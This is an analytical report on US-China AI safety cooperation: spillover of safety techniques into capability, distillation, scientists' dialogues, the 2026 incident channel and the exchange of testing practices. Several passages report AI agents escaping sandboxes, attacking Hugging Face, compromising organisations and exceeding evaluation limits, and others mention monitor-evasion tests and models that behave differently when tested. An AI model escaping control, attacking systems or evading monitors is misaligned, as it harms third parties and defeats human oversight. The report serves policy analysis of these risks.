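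None of this measures spillover directly. Spillover is the change in a model's capability when its developer adds a safety technique, but Ren and colleagues compared different models. Their high correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, but not that a technique that raises safety scores also makes a model more capable. Showing that would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without the technique. Ouyang and colleagues made a comparison close to this, and the result depended on the measure. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but InstructGPT scored lower on some tests.

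The correlations are still a reason to be wary of the label "safety". Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They attribute it to public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of treating anything by well-known safety researchers as safety work. A government could exploit the same confusion by asking a rival for help with "safety" and receiving methods that mostly make its models more capable.

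Later studies of AI agents find a looser connection between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to do better at multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues extended the blackmail comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could have been chance. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety also differed by company.

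Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to be cautious about all of these figures. Among their first seven models, those that did well on one safety test seemed to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues tested only a few more than 18 models, so the weaker correlations in the table may not hold for others.

Other comparisons suggest that greater capability does not make a model safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents make unsafe choices, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of a model's general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both rated very highly, but Gemini was one of the least safe models and Claude was much safer. In hazardous biology, the Shanghai AI Lab found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. On *HEARSAYBENCH*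 (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, GPT-6.1-sol scored far above the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on capability but barely above it on avoiding harm.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that fine-tuning aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than greater general capability would predict. If that holds widely, a rival will not become safe just by catching up in capability, and some methods can make its models safer without making them much more capable. But comparisons between models cannot show whether a typical technique adds 25 percent to safety and 2 percent to capability, as in Sheehan's rule of thumb, or has a much less favourable ratio.

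### What a company holds back

Companies' decisions about what to keep secret are another kind of evidence, because they reflect judgments about what would help competitors. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November 2026 assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic had also shown METR a private version of its risk report.

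The redacted evidence concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not a safety technique. Evaluators need this evidence to judge how soon a developer might build something it cannot control, but a competitor could presumably learn from it which uses of AI were working. This is a clear case of a company judging that evidence important for safety would also help its rivals.

Companies seem to have worried less about disclosing evidence of misbehaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Two states might likewise find it easier to discuss how their agents had misbehaved than how quickly those agents were improving.

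The comparison is loose. The assessments took place months apart and addressed different questions. A company also has commercial reasons to withhold information, so it may redact more than national security requires. Anthropic's competitors include American companies, so its idea of a harmful leak differs from the US government's.

### Published methods and copied answers

Advocates of sharing can reply that safety techniques would leak little capability compared with what rivals can already get elsewhere. Researchers have already published most alignment methods, and Chinese developers can gain far more capability by other means. The most disputed of these is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

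In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and copied capabilities including reasoning, programming and the skills of autonomous agents. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortened their timelines and cut their costs.

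A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November likewise finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), however, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

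The agencies' advisory describes the campaigns by the amount of text copied, without measuring the capability gained. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. Still, the advisory accuses six companies of a sustained effort, which they probably would not have made if they gained nothing from it.

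Judged by size alone, a typical safety dataset looks harmless. Kutasov and colleagues' dataset has 3 million tokens, several hundred times fewer than the billions in the advisory. But Claude wrote that dataset, so giving it to a Chinese laboratory would be small-scale distillation, focused on ethical advice instead of programming.

Distillation may also strengthen the case for sharing safety techniques, because it can weaken a model's safeguards, as it apparently did in DeepSeek's small models. A rival that copies American capabilities through distillation might have a powerful model with weak safeguards, and shared safety methods would then address a danger that already exists.

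But a small leak can still matter when there is already a large one. Losing a week matters little to a leader who is a year ahead. If distillation has already cut the lead to a month, losing another week takes away a quarter of what is left. American companies may also succeed in closing the grey market. The agencies advise them to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If this works, leaks through other channels will matter more.

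Distillation also mostly narrows the gap between developers, because it is hard to train a model far beyond the one whose answers it learns from. A technique that is new to everyone could improve the most capable models too. An exchange of engineers might give away how a developer trained its model, which the model's answers reveal little about.

A rival gains neither capability nor safety from an official copy of a method that is already published. It would gain something from an American engineer's experience of making the method work, but that experience is harder to confine to safety. For example, Google DeepMind's lesson about starting from a pretrained model concerns both alignment and keeping a model capable.

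### Which techniques are likely to leak most

The table is ordered from least to most likely spillover. This order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and it is somewhat uncertain because Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments often failed to predict which safety tests would correlate with capability.

| Type of technique | Likely spillover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed procedures and incident warnings | Very low | They record common knowledge or report a failure |
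| Verification tools | Very low | They confirm facts about a system without improving it, though they may expose other secrets |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, and tests for blackmail or flattery | Low | More capable models do not consistently do better on these tests |
| Monitors that watch a running model | Low for the model, higher for its owner | They leave the model unchanged but may let its owner use it more widely |
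| Alignment training aimed at values | Low to medium | It teaches few new skills, but a dependable agent is more useful |
| Interpretability | Uncertain | Some findings only help to detect problems, while others could improve training |
| Dangerous-capability tests with elicitation methods | High in the areas tested | They draw out abilities and give developers a target |
| General training from feedback, and methods for supervising very hard tasks | High | They reward better answers to almost any question |

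RAND's advice to keep talks away from core technical matters would rule out most of the lower half and probably some of the upper half. That would avoid the worst spillover but also exclude the alignment training that reduced harmful behaviour the most in the experiments on Qwen models.

A state can reduce the capability that leaks with some safety techniques by sharing only part of them. For instance, it could share a test of whether a model tries to evade its monitors but withhold the prompts that draw out the model's best performance. The recipient's results would then be less reliable, because a model that failed to evade the monitors might succeed with better prompts. The state could also share a finished interpretability tool for detecting deception but withhold findings about how models learn.

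Techniques for supervising very hard tasks belong at the bottom despite their importance for safety. They are meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. But a developer could also use a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones as a training signal, to improve a model in any subject where human experts can no longer mark the work. Sharing such a method could advance the frontier of AI capability if no rival has it, or close much of the gap between the leader and its rivals if only the leader has it.

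How long a technique has been public can matter more than what kind of technique it is. The human feedback method of 2022 made models much more useful, yet a government could explain it to a rival today and give away almost no capability, because developers everywhere have had years to read about it. An unpublished improvement to the same method might save the rival months of work.

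## What American and Chinese scientists and officials have exchanged

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have given the other an unpublished safety technique. Their talks have produced shared statements and one agreed practice, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Researchers in the two countries have exchanged techniques, mostly through published papers.

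The table groups the main contacts by what the two sides exchanged. A shared statement records a view both sides hold, and an agreed practice is a procedure both promise to follow.

| Contact | Who took part | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | Scholars and former officials | Views and a glossary |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025 | Scientists | Shared statements |
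| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Scientists, including some from AI companies | A shared list of research priorities |
| Joint papers | Mainly university researchers | Techniques, openly published |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials | Views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents | A shared statement on nuclear weapons |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Officials, then presidents | An agreed practice (the incident channel) |
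| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Presidents | A shared position on military AI, by the American account |

### Statements by scientists

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level, and to define "red lines" that would require any system crossing them to be shut down immediately.

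At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed specific red lines. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. It should not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and it should not mislead its designers about whether it might do any of these things. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI.

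In Venice in September 2024 the participants proposed that each country have an authority to register models and collect incident reports, and that these authorities agree on emergency plans. Before deploying a model whose capabilities exceeded certain thresholds, a developer would have to make a strong case that it was safe. New international funds would pay for independent research on safety and verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 the participants again asked for safety assurances from developers, and for red lines that other countries could verify.

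It is hard to trace any government or company decision to these statements. Two years after the Venice meeting, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the agreement, which gave officials a more immediate reason to make it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests may be another effect, since they covered most of the dangers on the Beijing list. But American developers were already testing for much the same dangers, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from those developers.

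The Chinese government used the phrase "under human control" in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, shortly before the scientists published their Ditchley statement. Xi Jinping's repeated wish to keep AI under human control may therefore not have come from the scientists, though it also sounds like their language.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came closer to technical work. More than 100 people contributed, including researchers from leading American AI companies, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They also pointed out that some safety research gives little competitive advantage, so even rivals have reason to share it. But the document lists problems that need solving, so an engineer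 could not make a model safer just by reading it.

In Track II dialogues, scholars and former officials have more often discussed military AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua began one in 2019. Participants compiled a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because two governments can hardly agree to report "incidents" if they mean different things by the word. They also discussed the danger of AI in nuclear command several years before the two presidents did. The dialogue may plausibly have influenced the presidents' 2024 statement, although officials had other sources of advice on such an obvious danger.

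### Joint papers

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues find that this cooperation extends to AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers, and it has remained so since. Still, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

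These figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they mostly cover research from before the present race. They also measure the number of papers, not their usefulness. A leading developer may learn very little from a joint paper on a small university model.

Co-authors probably exchange more technical knowledge than officials do. They see each other's failed experiments and learn which details of a method matter. Google DeepMind needed weeks to acquire this kind of tacit knowledge on its own.

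Universities and companies have guidelines for managing the risks of such collaboration. American researchers may have to check a partner against sanctions lists, for example, or consult a list of export-controlled goods and software. Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these tools are tailored to particular technologies. A university might therefore vet a Chinese co-author's employer without asking whether the proposed research would also make models more capable.

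Several of these researchers have a stake in the International Dialogues. Bengio, one of Bucknall's co-authors, helped to found them, and Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises them. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence that the dialogues work, though they don't affect the co-authorship counts.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it further. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides planned further dialogues, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but issued no joint statement in Geneva and held no second round before President Biden left office.

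In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe a broader agreement that also ruled out integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the White House's summary at the time mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. Under that wording, either country could still use AI to detect a launch or recommend a response, and a president with six minutes to decide might accept the recommendation.

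Each side gave up little by making the statement, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make the decision. The statement addressed the fear of an automated launch that NSCAI had described, but it included no means of verification, so each government had to take the other's word that it was complying.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They had announced few details by July. Lim and Kok report that in Beijing the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

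Some Americans valued the talks mainly for what they might reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that she also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to answer American questions about safety cautiously. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with arms inspections.

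### The incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the talks that followed. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

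Bessent proposed the system of incident warnings on 20 September, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He told reporters that it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

The two countries held these talks as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. This meant that senior leaders who already met regularly led the dialogue. But it also made economic officials responsible for discussing AI safety alongside tariffs and soybeans. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks might end too.

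Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced that they had established the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Their accounts differ slightly. China said another exchange would take place "in November 2026", according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The United States said "by November 2026" and called the subject "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

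The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI accident looked like a military attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

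Both countries have had incidents that such a channel might cover. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked OpenAI. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three organisations that month. Testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation.

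Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher who welcomed the American proposal, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. These would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

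A warning could help Beijing distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI agents on American computers attack a Chinese bank, and Beijing considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents and a false warning, as cover, after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, Beijing should raise its estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 percent. If none arrives, it should lower that estimate to about 13 percent, so it would have strong reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

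But Washington can warn only about incidents it knows of. If it hears of just half the accidents in time, it will send a warning after only 45 percent of them. A warning should then raise Beijing's belief in an accident to 60 percent, and silence should lower it to 44 percent. Beijing would learn much less from the channel, even if American officials were completely honest. Companies run most of the systems that might escape, and some discover their incidents late. Lim and Kok call the lack of private-sector involvement a key gap in the proposal.

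Emergency communication also depends on officials answering. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks both countries are well able to set up an alert system but questions whether they would use it effectively.

If the channel works, it will mainly reduce the risk that a state mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. Its effect on preventive action is less clear. One honest warning may show that a rival notices and admits its mistakes, but a long series of them would show that it keeps losing control of its AI, which could strengthen the motive to stop the rival's work.

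### A planned exchange of testing practices

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that several experts discussed the next steps at the Brookings Institution on 6 October. Kyle Chan said that the sharing of incident information he had proposed could begin partly with public material, before any negotiation of detailed disclosure rules. Sheehan, who had already recommended sharing tests for loss of control, also wanted exchanges on how to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build better sandboxes, the closed computing environments for running risky tests.

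Sandboxes seem an especially good subject for exchange. The escapes of 2026 gave developers in both countries a reason to care about them, and a stronger sandbox does not make the model inside it more intelligent. The main danger is that a laboratory that trusts its sandbox may offset the gain in safety by testing more dangerous models in it. Sharing exact designs could also help an attacker find weaknesses, so the two sides might prefer to exchange general lessons from past escapes.

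James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries expected to "exchange best practices" on how to test advanced models ahead of release and how to make sure that people stay in charge of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the prepared speech. This was the closest either government had publicly come to proposing an exchange of safety techniques.

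Bessent was describing an expectation, but some reports made it sound settled. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* says the two sides "will share" their testing practices, while Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) keeps the more tentative wording. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions a dialogue to guard against shared risks but not the exchange of testing practices. Xinhua may have omitted it for space, or because the Chinese government did not want to confirm something it had not yet agreed to.

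In an exchange of "best practices", officials might, for example, explain when a developer has to test a model, who reviews the results and what happens if the model fails. This would leak very little capability but could still help the United States, which has less experience than China with such procedures. The German Marshall Fund calls the American review of models before release only nominally voluntary.

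Engineers could instead exchange the tests themselves and their elicitation methods. Each side would learn more about the other's safeguards but leak more capability. Bessent did not specify which kind of exchange he meant. Economic officials could manage the first kind but would need technical staff for the second.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. These remarks come from Xinhua's account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

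The next day Bessent told CNBC of a more definite result, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

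If both governments accept Bessent's version, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account mentions only Xi's general call for human control, not an agreement on military decisions. Bessent's wording is also vague. A human could be "involved" in a decision by approving a list of 500 targets in ten minutes or by studying each target for an hour.

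Both governments had promised a separate exchange on AI for November, but it is unclear whether officials held it. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

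### What each government will not accept

Trump opposes international control of AI and most new limits on its development. In September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, before his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these statements with the private talks on incident warnings.

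The two positions are partly compatible. A government can exchange warnings and testing methods without accepting limits on what it builds, which is close to what Sheehan means by "AI safety in parallel". But an administration that resists new rules at home may have few safety requirements to share, and would find it hard to promise that American companies will use what it learns from China.

Washington has kept its controls on chips separate from the safety talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. Through the same months, Americans continued to accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing calls the accusations groundless.

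According to Lim and Kok, the Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Roytburg writes that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in Washington. Sheehan advises the United States to reject that kind of trade. But Beijing may find it odd to discuss common dangers with a government that is trying to keep Chinese developers behind.

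Other countries share this suspicion. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. At the Security Council in September, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries would have much less reason to raise this objection to a safety technique they could run on their own chips, without an inspector, than to a limit on training runs, even if the limit did more to prevent a loss of control.

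The Chinese ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, defended cooperation at the November dinner where Bessent spoke. According to The Yeshiva World, he said it might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". Both governments therefore wanted the talks to continue, though neither had offered to slow its own AI development in return.

### Effects on laboratories and on fear

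The evidence that official contact has made any laboratory safer is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in September, before the Washington summit, but gave their own safety reasons. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies "should justify recklessness".

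Laboratories have learned more from what others publish. Google DeepMind has used Anthropic's techniques, for example, and Li and colleagues have worked on Alibaba's open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use closed American models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked these attempts, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, described this to the Security Council. In each case, engineers could use the method or model without asking either government to arrange an exchange.

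The analysts in ABC News's report on the summit expected only modest progress between the governments. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". These are informed opinions and do not measure how either government's fears have changed.

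American officials' public statements show little change in their main fear. In June Bessent called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November, after the New York talks and two more presidential meetings, he still described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He may have learned something reassuring in private but kept quiet because praising Chinese safeguards would have been unpopular in Washington.

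The gap between the countries' AI models also narrowed while their officials were talking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 9 percent in May. Talks about safeguards could help in this situation, but based on the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, talks that also revealed how close the race was might make it more dangerous.

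Even basic information about China's AI rules may not have reached Trump. In an interview released on 8 November, he said that he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He may have meant only limits on how fast developers can advance. But China has required companies to register and test certain models for years, so an American president who believed it had no rules at all would overestimate how recklessly it was racing. Officials could correct that mistake by comparing published regulations, without sharing any safety techniques.
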